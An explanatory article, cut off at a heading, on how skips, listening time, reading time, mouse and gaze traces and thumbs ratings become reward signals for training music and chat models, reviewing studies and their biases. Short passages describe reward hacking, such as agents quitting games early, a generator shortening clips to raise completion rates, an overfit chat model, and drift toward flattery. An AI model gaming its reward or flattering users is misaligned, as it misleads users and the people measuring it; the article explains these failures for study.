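# Implicit User Feedback as a Reward Signal: Skips, Listening Time and Missing Ratings

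## How user behaviour becomes a training reward

Implicit user feedback is behaviour that a product records while people use it, and that its makers treat as evidence of what those people thought. Researchers on recommender systems and search engines have worked with it since the 1990s. Companies now also use it to train generative models, which write text or compose music on request. They turn behaviour into labels, fit a scoring model to the labels, and adjust the generative model until its outputs score higher.

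A user asks a music generator for a song and gets two 30-second clips. The user stops clip A after 8 seconds, plays clip B to the end and leaves without rating either. The log contains the request, the two audio files, the model version and a few timestamps. The people who train the model also want to know whether clip B was good or just less bad than clip A, whether the user stopped clip A because it sounded bad or because it ignored the request, and whether anyone was still in the room while clip B played. They can only infer these things from the log by making assumptions.

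A real log shows why the assumptions matter. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people compare clips from two music generators, and includes one complete record of a request for a Celtic punk song. By the timestamps, the user played about 49 seconds of a 192-second clip and all of a 30-second one. The completion rate (time played divided by the length of the item) was about 25% for the long clip and 100% for the short one. The user then voted for the long clip and wrote that its music quality was much higher. Without that vote, a trainer who ranked the clips by completion rate would have picked the wrong winner, while ranking them by seconds played would have given the right one. We can't tell from a single log how often this happens.

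The vote in that record is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement of an output, like a thumbs-up or a star rating. The timestamps are implicit feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division, in which people give explicit feedback consciously and a reward model can use it directly, while implicit feedback needs processing first. The paper also treats all feedback as a measurement, taken in a particular state of the user, the interface and the model, which somebody must translate into a reward. Even a thumbs-up needs some translation, though less than eight seconds of audio does.

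Engagement and quality are also easy to confuse. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, in minutes, messages or days active. One measure of it is retention, the share of users who return after a stated period. Quality is how well an output serves what the user would want on reflection and with the facts. A server can record engagement, but every study has to use a substitute for quality, such as raters' votes or a check of factual accuracy, and readers need to know which. Engagement and quality often rise together, but a person may also play a song through while washing up, or send a chatbot twenty messages because the earlier answers were useless. If one word covered both, a model that kept people busy for longer would be better by definition, and nobody could ask whether training for engagement does harm.

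### From log to label

Logs have to record each output together with its context and the user's behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The context in this case is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the character's description and the conversation so far. Before training, Meta filters the logs for privacy and safety, discards near-duplicate prompts and limits each character to at most 3% of the conversations, so the training set already differs from what users as a whole did.

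Next comes the label. Standard recommenders give a song that someone heard almost to the end the same positive label as a song that person abandoned early, as *MusicRec* (2026), a paper on music recommendation, points out. Its remedy is a completion ratio for each song $i$:

$$c_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\max(0,\, t_{i+1} - t_i)}{d_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which song $i$ appears in the log, $t_{i+1}$ is the time of the next event in the same session and $d_i$ is the length of the song. The gap between events stands in for listening time because the dataset, LastFM-1K, has no record of playback. Clip A would get 8/30, or about 0.27. Clip B would get no label because no event follows it in its session. A product that logs when playback stops avoids this problem, but it still can't detect whether anyone is listening.

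The trainer could also record something coarser, either that the user finished B but not A, or that the user preferred B to A. The first treats each clip separately and assumes that playing to the end means something in itself. The second assumes that the user was comparing the clips. Both rely on the skip (leaving an item before its end, usually within a fixed time from its start), which can have causes other than dislike. Most outputs also never get a rating, so the trainer has to decide what, if anything, a missing rating means.

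In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) used behaviour more cautiously with MusicLM, Google's text-to-music model. Each request produced two 20-second clips, and the user could give a trophy to one of them or to neither. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the user had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs. They used this behaviour only to confirm that the user had heard both clips being compared.

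### Fitting the reward model

Labels exist only for outputs that some user has already encountered. To score new outputs, the trainer fits a reward model, which takes a request $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list several benefits of making this a separate step: the trainer can fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning, test it in isolation, and keep training the generator on outputs that no human has labelled.

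Fitting means adjusting the reward model until a loss, a measure of its errors, is as small as possible. For labels of the form "A was preferred to B" the usual choice comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers A by the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

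The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. With $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two outputs score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen output scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap in Elo points predicts who wins.

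For labels of the form "the signal occurred or did not", the standard loss is binary cross-entropy. Let $s$ be 1 if the user did the thing in question (finished the clip, say) and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the model's predicted probability that it would happen:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signal}} = -\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The loss is again minus the log of the probability the model gave to what the user did. If the model gave finishing a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a user who finishes and 2.30 for one who doesn't. A reward model of this type is called a signal model. Nie and colleagues built one for each of several behaviours, including whether the user writes again within ten minutes of a reply.

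What the scores can mean depends on the loss. Adding five points to every score for a given request leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so a model fitted with it can rank clip B above clip A but cannot represent that both are poor. A signal model gives an absolute number, but that number is only the probability of a behaviour. It also sets $s = 0$ whenever the signal is absent, so a model fitted to thumbs-ups treats a clip the user never thought of rating the same as one the user considered and chose not to praise.

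The reward model that Cideron and colleagues fitted to users' trophies predicted the user's choice in 60% of the held-out test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Members of the team judged 156 of the pairs themselves and also agreed with the users 60% of the time. Musical taste varies, and much of the error may be impossible for any model to remove. Training MusicLM on the reward model's scores still improved it: evaluators preferred the new model's clips to the original's 74% of the time, excluding ties. A reward model can evidently misjudge many individual pairs and still provide a useful training signal on average.

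### Using the scores

Rejection sampling is the gentler way to use a reward model. The generator produces several responses to a request, the trainer keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold, and the generator then trains to imitate the responses that were kept. Nie and colleagues used their signal models only for rejection sampling, and used only the two for continuing the conversation and for the thumbs-up, because the behavioural data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

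The more forceful way is reinforcement learning. The generator produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Trainers almost always add a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In its simplest form the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

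where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy, typically the generator as it was before. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the outputs that the new generator produces. It is zero while the two agree and grows as the new generator favours outputs that the old one rarely made. An output that has become ten times as probable contributes 2.3 to that average, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it has to earn about 0.23 extra points of reward to be worth it.

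The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the old generator's outputs, so its scores for very different outputs are extrapolations. But the penalty limits only how far the generator moves. It penalises a small drift towards flattery as much as an equally small drift towards better melodies, and if the reward does not match what people want, it only slows the damage. Meta's version constrains the generator even less, because its reference copy is a moving average that includes intermediate checkpoints and so shifts during training.

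The last step is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares their behaviour. Meta typically gives each version 10% of traffic for a week and reports two figures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among those who used the product at all. Reporting both is useful because depth excludes everyone who stayed away, so a model could raise it by driving off casual users.

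The penalty and the test are there to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without producing the result the reward was meant to represent. Kaufmann and colleagues cite game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points. A music generator rewarded for completion rate could raise it by making shorter clips. Something close to this happened with the twelfth version of Meta's chat model. On prompts from real users, Meta's reward model scored that version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

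That model failed on engagement itself, so an A/B test could expose the failure. Its scores had diverged from the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Behaviour can also diverge from quality, and counting behaviour can't reveal that, even in a well-randomised experiment.

### Where the method came from

In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (1998), Oard and Kim asked whether behaviour could replace ratings, which people found too much effort to give. They sorted the useful behaviours into examining an item, keeping it (such as by saving or printing it) and referring to it, as in a reply or a citation. Earlier studies of Usenet discussion groups had found that people spent longer reading the articles they rated highly. Oard and Kim suggested that a system could either infer a rating from each observation and then predict future ratings, or predict the behaviour and then infer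 the item's worth. A signal model takes the second approach. The only example of it they knew was a simplified system from 1993, which assumed that the longer people would read an article, the more desirable it was.

Research on search engines gave a reason to distrust that sort of assumption. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims noted that three ranking methods of clearly different quality had drawn clicks at almost the same average position, around sixth. People click on the most promising links they see, so a click shows a relative preference rather than an absolute judgment of quality. Someone who clicks on the third link after passing over the second probably prefers the third. Joachims trained a ranking function on such pairs from 260 queries by about 20 users, with constraints that kept it fairly close to the original rankings, much as the drift penalty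 later did. Compared with Google, it drew more clicks on 29 queries and fewer on 13. A later eye-tracking study, which Joachims describes in *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search*, supported the relative interpretation of clicks.

The remaining step came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of software agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robots, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss and trained the agents on its scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They also had to keep collecting comparisons during training, or the agent would exploit weaknesses in the learned reward. They had to pay contractors for each new batch,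 whereas a company with a popular product gets new behaviour to learn from every time it releases a model.

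## What skips, listening time and reading time measure

Most of the behavioural data that a company collects this way reduces to two timestamps, when an output started and when the user left it. Researchers have derived several measures from these timestamps, which can give conflicting results for the same few seconds of listening.

### Seconds, percentages and cutoffs

Let $t$ be the time a user spent on an output and $d$ the output's length. Dwell time is $t$. Researchers use the term mostly for text, where it runs from when a page or an answer appears to when the reader leaves. The completion rate is $t/d$, capped at 1, and a skip usually means that $t$ fell below a cutoff $\tau$.

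Studies use different cutoffs for what counts as a skip. *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation with Negative Feedback-informed Contrastive Learning* (2024) counts a skip whenever the next event in the log starts within 30 seconds of the track's start. Spotify's public data has three grades of skip, which *Leveraging Negative Signals with Self-Attention for Sequential Music Recommendation* (2023) lists as "played very briefly", "played briefly" and "played mostly (but not completely)". The data does not include the cutoffs in seconds for these grades.

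A 25-second play covers 14% of a three-minute track but 83% of a 30-second clip. If a trainer counts any play over 50% as a success, only the play of the clip qualifies, whereas the 30-second rule counts both plays as skips.

| What the user did | Dwell time | Completion rate | Skip under the 30-second rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a 3-minute track after 25 seconds | 25 s | 14% | Yes |
| Left a 30-second clip after 25 seconds | 25 s | 83% | Yes |
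| Played a 20-second clip to the end and went straight on to another | 20 s | 100% | Yes |
| Left a 3-minute track after 100 seconds | 100 s | 56% | No |
| Fell asleep during a 3-minute track | 180 s | 100% | No |

The 30-second rule suits songs that last three or four minutes. For a generator like MusicLM, with its 20-second clips, the rule would record a skip whenever a user went straight on to the next clip, even if they had enjoyed the last one. Percentage cutoffs also suit short items poorly, and Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra call them naive for short video in *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*. A viewer may be halfway through an eight-second video before working out what it is.

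### Why people skip, and why they don't

People skip good songs because the mood is wrong, they heard the song that morning, they were looking for a different one, the introduction drags, or their bus has arrived. A recommender can still use some of these reasons, since it can play the same song at a better time. Someone training a music generator wants to know whether it should make more music like that song, and a skip made because the bus arrived doesn't help answer that question.

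The best public evidence on skipping in ordinary use comes from Spotify. Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan (2019) released 160 million listening sessions from about two months of 2018 in *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset*. Each session has 10 to 20 tracks with no more than 60 seconds between them. The sessions draw on radio, personalised mixes, users' own collections and 100 popular playlists.

Skips are very common in this data, but the reported rates differ. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) found about as many skipped plays as unskipped ones, and the sample in *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation with Negative Feedback-informed Contrastive Learning* was also about half skips. Brost and colleagues give a non-skip rate of 34 to 35% and say they used the strictest definition of a skip, "very briefly". But a track skipped after playing very briefly also counts as a skip under the looser definitions,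 so the strict skip rate can't be 65% if the looser rates are near 50%. The 34 to 35% is more likely the share of tracks that people played in full. *Leveraging Negative Signals with Self-Attention for Sequential Music Recommendation* reports only about 15% skips in its subset. Its totals come to between four and five tracks a session, but every session in the released data has at least ten, so the subset is probably missing many plays.

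The gap is far wider between products. In listening histories that the music site Last.fm gathered from 2005 to 2009, before streaming took over, the 30-second rule finds a skip in 0.8% of plays. By 2018, the skip rate was about sixty times higher because skipping had become a normal way to use the product, not because music had become worse. A skip therefore carried much less information about any one song.

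Brost and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with a song that came on because the previous one had finished than with a song they had just picked by hand. Their explanation is "lean-back" listening, where people put music on and leave it alone. People were also more likely to skip if they had already skipped in the same session. A song's position in the session made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that people skip more while they are settling in. Longer sessions had more skips, but the dataset measures length in tracks, and someone who skips a lot gets through more tracks in the same amount of time.

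Spotify built a public contest on this regularity. *Session-based Sequential Skip Prediction via Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) explains that entrants saw everything a user had done in the first half of a session, but only the identities of the tracks in the second half. They had to predict which of those later tracks the user would play only briefly. *Sequential modeling of Sessions using Recurrent Neural Networks for Skip Prediction* (2019) reports that the contest scored only this grade of skip. A model can predict some of these skips by recognising a restless listener, whatever the songs are, so a company that reports accurate skip predictions has not yet shown that its signal model responds to anything in the music. A better test would hold the listener fixed and vary the song. The Spotify data has a subset for roughly this purpose, in which the shuffle function picked tracks from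 a playlist uniformly at random, so the order did not depend on a prediction of what the user would like.

Full plays should be treated with as much suspicion as skips. Brost and colleagues noticed that users in the longest sessions rarely changed playlist, and suggested that some of them were asleep. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) had met the same problem with television viewers a decade earlier, when they built a recommender from the channel logs of about 300,000 television boxes in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. If a set stayed on one channel all evening, somebody had probably chosen only the first programme. They therefore gave less weight to later programmes after each change of channel, counting the third as half and the fifth as almost nothing. A music product could do the same if it logs why each track started, but the discount would miss a listener who picks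 one long track and leaves the room.

### Reading time and the answer that was short enough

Text has no playing time, so trainers use how long people spend on it. Whether that time reflects their opinion seems to depend on the task. The Usenet readers in the early studies spent longer on articles they rated highly. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reviews that finding alongside others. Claypool and colleagues found that reading time and scrolling predicted relevance in web browsing. Kelly and Belkin found that reading time did not indicate relevance in document searches, because it varied so much between people and tasks. Fox and colleagues found that the total time people spent with a search engine indicated how satisfied they were.

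People read news for its own sake and stop when they lose interest, but someone who asks a chatbot how many grams are in an ounce wants one number. If the answer opens with "28.35", they may leave within three seconds. Another person may leave just as quickly because the answer opens with a paragraph on the history of the avoirdupois system. The logged dwell time is the same in both cases.

Search researchers use the term "good abandonment" for when a user leaves a page of results without clicking because the page itself contained the answer. A system that counts every missing click as a failure therefore gives low scores to some of its best pages. Counting every missing click as a success would also be wrong. When Joachims and colleagues showed some participants Google's results in reverse order, clicks per search fell from 0.80 to 0.64. These participants had to answer a question aloud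 before they could move on, so the drop came from the links looking worse.

A trainer needs more than dwell time to separate the two cases. The type of request helps, because an essay takes longer to read than a unit conversion. The user's next message also helps, because dissatisfied users often rephrase their question. The trainer also has to account for the length of the answer and, in a product that displays text as the model writes it, the time the user spends waiting. Otherwise, a slower model would get longer dwell times even if its answers were no better. Rewarding dwell time directly favours answers that delay the information the user wants, such as a unit conversion that gives the number of grams in the last paragraph.

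### Errors that average out and errors that don't

All the measures so far look unreliable. Some of their errors will average out over billions of plays, depending on whether they affect all outputs equally.

Take the easy case first. A fraction $p$ of listeners like an output, and the log should record a positive label for each of them. With probability $e$, though, something unrelated to the output flips the label, so that a person who liked it gets recorded as a skip, or the reverse. The share of positive labels is then

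$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

For two outputs A and B with the same flip rate, the leading $e$ cancels:

$$q_A - q_B = (1-2e)(p_A - p_B).$$

The difference shrinks but keeps its sign as long as $e$ is below one half. If 60% of listeners like A, 50% like B, and 40% of labels flip, then $1-2e = 0.2$ and the measured gap falls from ten percentage points to two. The amount of data needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square, so the trainer needs about $1/0.2^2 = 25$ times as much. By the usual standard (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), this means about 9,800 plays of each output, compared with about 385 if the labels were clean. A popular app can collect that many quickly. At $e = 0.5$, the labels contain no information about which output listeners prefer, so more data doesn't help.

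The error $e$ cancels only if it is the same for both outputs. If listeners fell asleep to everything equally often, their accidental full plays would not bias the comparison. But people put on ambient music to fall asleep, so ambient tracks collect more of these plays than punk tracks do. Because this error depends on the output, it is a bias, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

Length is the clearest example, because longer tracks are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose that 80% of listeners want to hear a four-minute track A to the end and 60% want to hear a 30-second clip B to the end. Every minute, a phone or a doorbell interrupts 10% of the people still listening. The chance of no interruption is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, for A and about 95% for B. So 52% of listeners finish A and 57% finish B. B gets the higher completion rate even though fewer people want to hear all of it, and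 with a million plays the trainer would be certain of this wrong ranking.

Seconds played is biased the other way, toward longer items. Someone who abandons A after a minute has still played it for twice as long as B lasts. *DVR* (2022), a paper on short-video recommendation, concludes that video length affects watch time so strongly that raw watch time can't measure preference, and that only comparisons between videos of similar length are fair. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) plotted more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, and found that watch time rose with video length.

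Zhan and colleagues also found that Kuaishou showed its users more and more long videos over 11 months, which they attribute to the platform's goal of maximising watch time. Models then trained on data that over-represented long videos, which reinforced the shift. The researchers argue that a model that predicts watch time should account for length, because long videos take longer to watch, but that length alone should not decide which videos people see. A recommender is at least limited to videos that other people made, whereas training can change the length of everything a generator produces.

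### Confidence, weights and comparisons

Later work still builds on three different interpretations of user behaviour, from papers on television, online video and web search.

Hu and colleagues argued that watching time measures how sure one can be that a viewer likes a programme, rather than how much the viewer likes it. Someone's favourite film may be one they watch once, while they see a series they quite like every week. So they split the record in two. Let $r_{ui}$ be the number of times user $u$ watched programme $i$, with 0.7 for 70% of a single showing. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if $r_{ui}$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

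$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\, r_{ui},$$

and they found that $\alpha = 40$ worked well. A viewer who saw 70% of a show gets a preference of 1 with confidence 29, and one who saw it twice gets a preference of 1 with confidence 81. An unwatched show gets a preference of 0 with confidence 1, because the viewer may never have heard of it. The model gives each user a vector $x_u$ and each programme a vector $y_i$, and fits them by minimising

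$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,\big(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i\big)^2$$

plus a penalty on large vectors. A mistake about a show that someone watched twice therefore costs 81 times as much as the same mistake about a show they never turned on.

The team tested this by training on four weeks of viewing and ranking all the programmes for each user in the following week. They removed shows the user had already seen during training, then scored each method by how far down the list the programmes people watched appeared, so lower scores were better. A random order would score 50%, and ranking by popularity scored 16.5%. A model that treated viewing time as a rating scored 13.4%. A model that used only whether the user had watched a programme scored 10.5%, and adding the confidence levels lowered that to 8.6%.

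That is good evidence against using play time as a rating, but weaker evidence that the amount of time matters even as a measure of confidence. For these television logs, where some recorders had taped the same show for hundreds of hours, the researchers replaced $r_{ui}$ in the formula with $\log(1 + r_{ui}/10^{-8})$. The divisor is so small that the curve is nearly flat, and a show watched twice gets at most about 1.4 times the confidence of one that the viewer left after 1% of its length. Most of the improvement must have come from giving watched shows far more confidence than unwatched ones. The improvement was also measured only by how well the method predicted what people would watch next, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to test whether a recommender finds things people would otherwise have missed.

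YouTube began to predict how long users would watch a video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that used logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to model whether a user clicked on a video they were shown, with examples weighted by watch time. According to *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that explains the method, a video the user watched counts as many times as the number of seconds watched, and a video the user ignored counts once.

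Logistic regression estimates odds, the ratio of positives to negatives. If YouTube shows $N$ videos and users watch $k$ of them for times $T_1, \dots, T_k$, the weighted odds are

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_j}{N-k} = \frac{\bar{T}}{1 - k/N},$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average watch time per video shown, with ignored videos counted as zero. When people click on few of the videos they see, the denominator on the right is close to 1 and the odds are very nearly the expected watch time. With 1,000 videos shown and 20 watched for five minutes each, the true average is 6.0 seconds and the odds come to 6.1.

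The approximation fails when people watch most of the videos they are shown. If they watched 900 of the 1,000, the odds would be ten times the true average. If every video starts automatically, there are no negatives and the formula divides by zero. *SWaT* (2024) points out that this rules out the method for most short-video apps, where videos play automatically. A music generator that plays each new clip as soon as it is ready would have the same problem.

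Both methods use time as a weight, but they estimate different things. The television model estimates whether a viewer would like a programme. The YouTube model estimates seconds of watch time, so a video can score higher just for being longer, and Zhan and colleagues argue that the heavier weights on long videos amplify the bias they saw at Kuaishou. The model may predict watch time accurately, but using its output to measure quality assumes that longer viewing means a better video, which YouTube's calculation doesn't establish.

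Joachims and colleagues treated clicks as relative preferences instead of absolute scores, as Joachims had done in earlier work. This makes sense only if users see the links they skip. To check this, the group tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students read roughly from top to bottom and looked at more links above the one they clicked than below it.

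Participants also looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. To see whether the first was better, the researchers asked separate judges to rank the results by how promising they looked. When the judges preferred the first link, participants clicked on that link alone 19 times and on the second alone once. When the judges preferred the second link, participants clicked on the first alone five times and on the second alone twice. The numbers are small, but the pattern held in a group for whom the researchers had secretly swapped the top two results. People trusted Google's order, and they also clicked on worse links when all the links were worse, so a click did not indicate the same quality on every page of results.

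The resulting rule is called "click > skip above". If a user clicks on links 1, 3 and 5, the trainer infers that link 3 is better than link 2, and that link 5 is better than links 2 and 4. The click on link 1 supports no inference, because there was no link above it to skip. These inferences agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Accuracy was similar (83.0%) when the researchers reversed the order of the results, so people's trust in the order had little effect on the rule.

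Two rules that sound just as sensible did worse. The first was that a link clicked later is better than one clicked earlier, since the user had seen more by then. It agreed with the judges 67% of the time in the first round of the study and 47% in the second, no better than chance. The second was that a clicked link is better than the one just below it. It looked accurate on Google's normal results, but a rule can agree with the judges simply by repeating the existing ranking. The researchers calculated that a user who always clicked the first link without looking would have given this rule a score of 62.4%.

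Comparisons work because they cancel out whatever affects both options equally. The user who stopped clip A after eight seconds and played clip B to the end may have been impatient that day, but was equally impatient with both clips. Differences between the clips, such as their length or which one played first, do not cancel out. A comparison also requires two options that the user encountered, so a chatbot that gives one answer at a time provides nothing to compare.

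### Mouse movements and eye movements

A stop time gives only a rough picture of how someone reads. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed records work better. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 59 of them after quality checks. Each worker picked topics from a list of Wikipedia titles, asked a language model at least three questions about each topic, and judged the answers. Some tasks showed answers from two models side by side, and others showed answers from only one. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

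The dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 of these interactions, of which 695 are side-by-side comparisons. (The paper gives the same total for the 83 workers who took part before the exclusions, so the final number may be a little lower.) Some people read steadily to the end, some went back to reread, and some barely read at all. The mouse followed the eyes closely on long answers, where people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones.

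The researchers then tried to predict which of the two answers a worker preferred. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The answers came from four capable models on topics the workers did not know well, so they contained few obvious errors. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was right 64% of the time using features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the reader reached. The further people read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it.

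The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the test pairs helped to pick the features. The researchers fitted a forest to all the data and kept the 50 features it relied on most. Only then did they run cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. Without the selection step, the forest got 60.7%. Some of the difference may be real, because dropping useless features often helps, but 61% is the safer figure. With 695 pairs, the sampling error on any of these accuracies is also about two points.

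A second leak is possible because some features cover the whole session, including the time workers spent filling in the form that asked which answer they preferred. Mouse movements from that time could reflect a decision the worker had already made, and ordinary users would have no such form.

Next the researchers used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models of one to four billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the collected answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable without a separate round of scoring. They used GPT-4.1-mini to compare each model's answers to 300 questions before and after DPO and score them from 1 to 10.

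| Source of the preferences | Accuracy on pairs | Gain in score from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Text plus behaviour | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Random forest, mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest, gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest, mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own stated preferences | n/a | 0.11 |

The abstract reports that accuracy rose from 55% to 64% and that the gain from training nearly tripled, from 0.12 to 0.35. Both claims match the results, but they describe different models. The forest with 64% accuracy produced a gain of only 0.19, while the gain of 0.35 came from a model that used mouse data without gaze data. Chang and colleagues suspect that the full model overfitted to noise in the webcam data. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse model's lead over text alone is probably not due to chance, although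 this model was the best of several variants and the gains were measured on a ten-point scale.

The last row is evidence that behaviour can help to clean up stated preferences, or to indicate which ones to trust. It doesn't prove that behaviour works better than asking people, because the comparison isn't fair. The forests gave a confidence with each prediction, so the researchers could use a version of DPO that gives more weight to the pairs with the highest confidence. The workers' stated preferences came without a confidence, so the researchers trained on them with ordinary DPO. The forests had also learned from the workers' preferences.

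Evidence from human judges is more limited. Workers rated one of the eight models' answers to 30 questions, and preferred the answers it gave after training on the mouse-and-gaze forest to those it gave before. They did not rate the mouse-only version, which had produced the largest gain. Two workers who rated the same answer agreed only weakly (a correlation of about 0.25).

The larger doubt is whether these results carry over to ordinary use. The workers were paid and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, so they couldn't leave after three seconds because the answer was good enough. The study therefore contains no good abandonment, the case in which reading time is most misleading. The quality checks also excluded workers who looked at the text too rarely. A real product's data would include such people, and there may be many of them.

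The text and behaviour features together explained only about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5 that workers gave to single answers, partly because workers rarely changed their scores within a session. The result still fits the Google study, where behaviour also worked better for comparisons than for absolute scores. The forest also takes the behaviour as an input, so it can't score an answer until somebody has read it. Before each further round of training, a company would have to show the new model's answers to users and record how they read them.

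## How thumbs and reactions differ from passive signals

A thumbs-up takes much less guesswork to interpret than listening or reading time because the user has stated an opinion. But most users never state one, and those who do may mean something other than what the trainer assumes. The two kinds of feedback differ on at least six points.

| | Thumbs, stars and votes | Skips, listening time and reading time |
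|---|---|---|
| Volume | A small share of outputs | Nearly every output that somebody opens |
| Clarity of direction | Clear, though the reason is often missing | The same few seconds can mean success or failure |
| Who supplies it | People who choose to rate | Everyone whose use the product logs |
| When it is given | At one moment, usually soon after the output | Throughout use, and later if the product logs return visits |
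| What it refers to | One output in theory, sometimes the whole product in the user's mind | The item that was open, plus whatever else made the user stay or leave |
| Whether the user knows | Knows about the vote, but often not about the data sent with it | Rarely thinks of it as feedback |

Langfuse, whose software logs how people use language-model products, takes the usual view in its documentation that explicit feedback is a clear but rare signal of satisfaction, while implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous. Explicit feedback does show more clearly whether a reaction is positive or negative. If a user leaves three seconds after getting a unit conversion, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would show whether they were satisfied or annoyed, which reading time can't do. But satisfaction is only part of quality, and a user can be satisfied with a bad answer.

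Thumbs and reactions differ from passive signals partly in timing. People who rate code before running it are judging how it reads, and people who rate advice about a quarrel usually do so before talking to the other person. A product can record passive signals later, such as whether the person came back the next day, but the longer the delay, the harder it is to tell which output caused the behaviour.

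### How many people rate

The figure most often quoted is that 1 to 3% of users rate answers. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue for training on the dissatisfaction that people express in conversation, and *Human Feedback Latency* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, treats it as a structural fact about software. *DRIFT* cites a "quick guide" to user feedback that Tuomas Lounamaa wrote in May 2024 for the blog of Nebuly, a company that sells analytics for language-model products and benefits if its customers think thumbs are too rare to rely on. The figure may still be about right, but it is best treated as a rough order of magnitude because *DRIFT* adds no count of its own.

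It is also a share of users, which is different from the rating propensity, the probability that a user rates a given output. If 2% of users ever rate anything and each of them rates one answer in ten, only 0.2% of answers get a rating, assuming raters use the product as much as everyone else.

Even 1% of users is plenty for a large product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from April 2025, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and 1% of them would be five million people. A start-up with 10,000 users would hear from 100. But five million volunteers can differ from the other 495 million users just as much as 100 differ from the other 9,900, so having more raters doesn't make them representative.

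People seem readier to express opinions in the conversation itself. Wang and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, a set of about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled the users' reactions. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%. A share of conversations can't be compared directly with a share of users, and the labels are a model's interpretation of what people wrote. Still, complaints outnumbered praise by more than two to one, and thumbs may well skew negative too. Langfuse says unhappy users are more likely to give explicit feedback, which it lists as a drawback.

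### What people think they are rating

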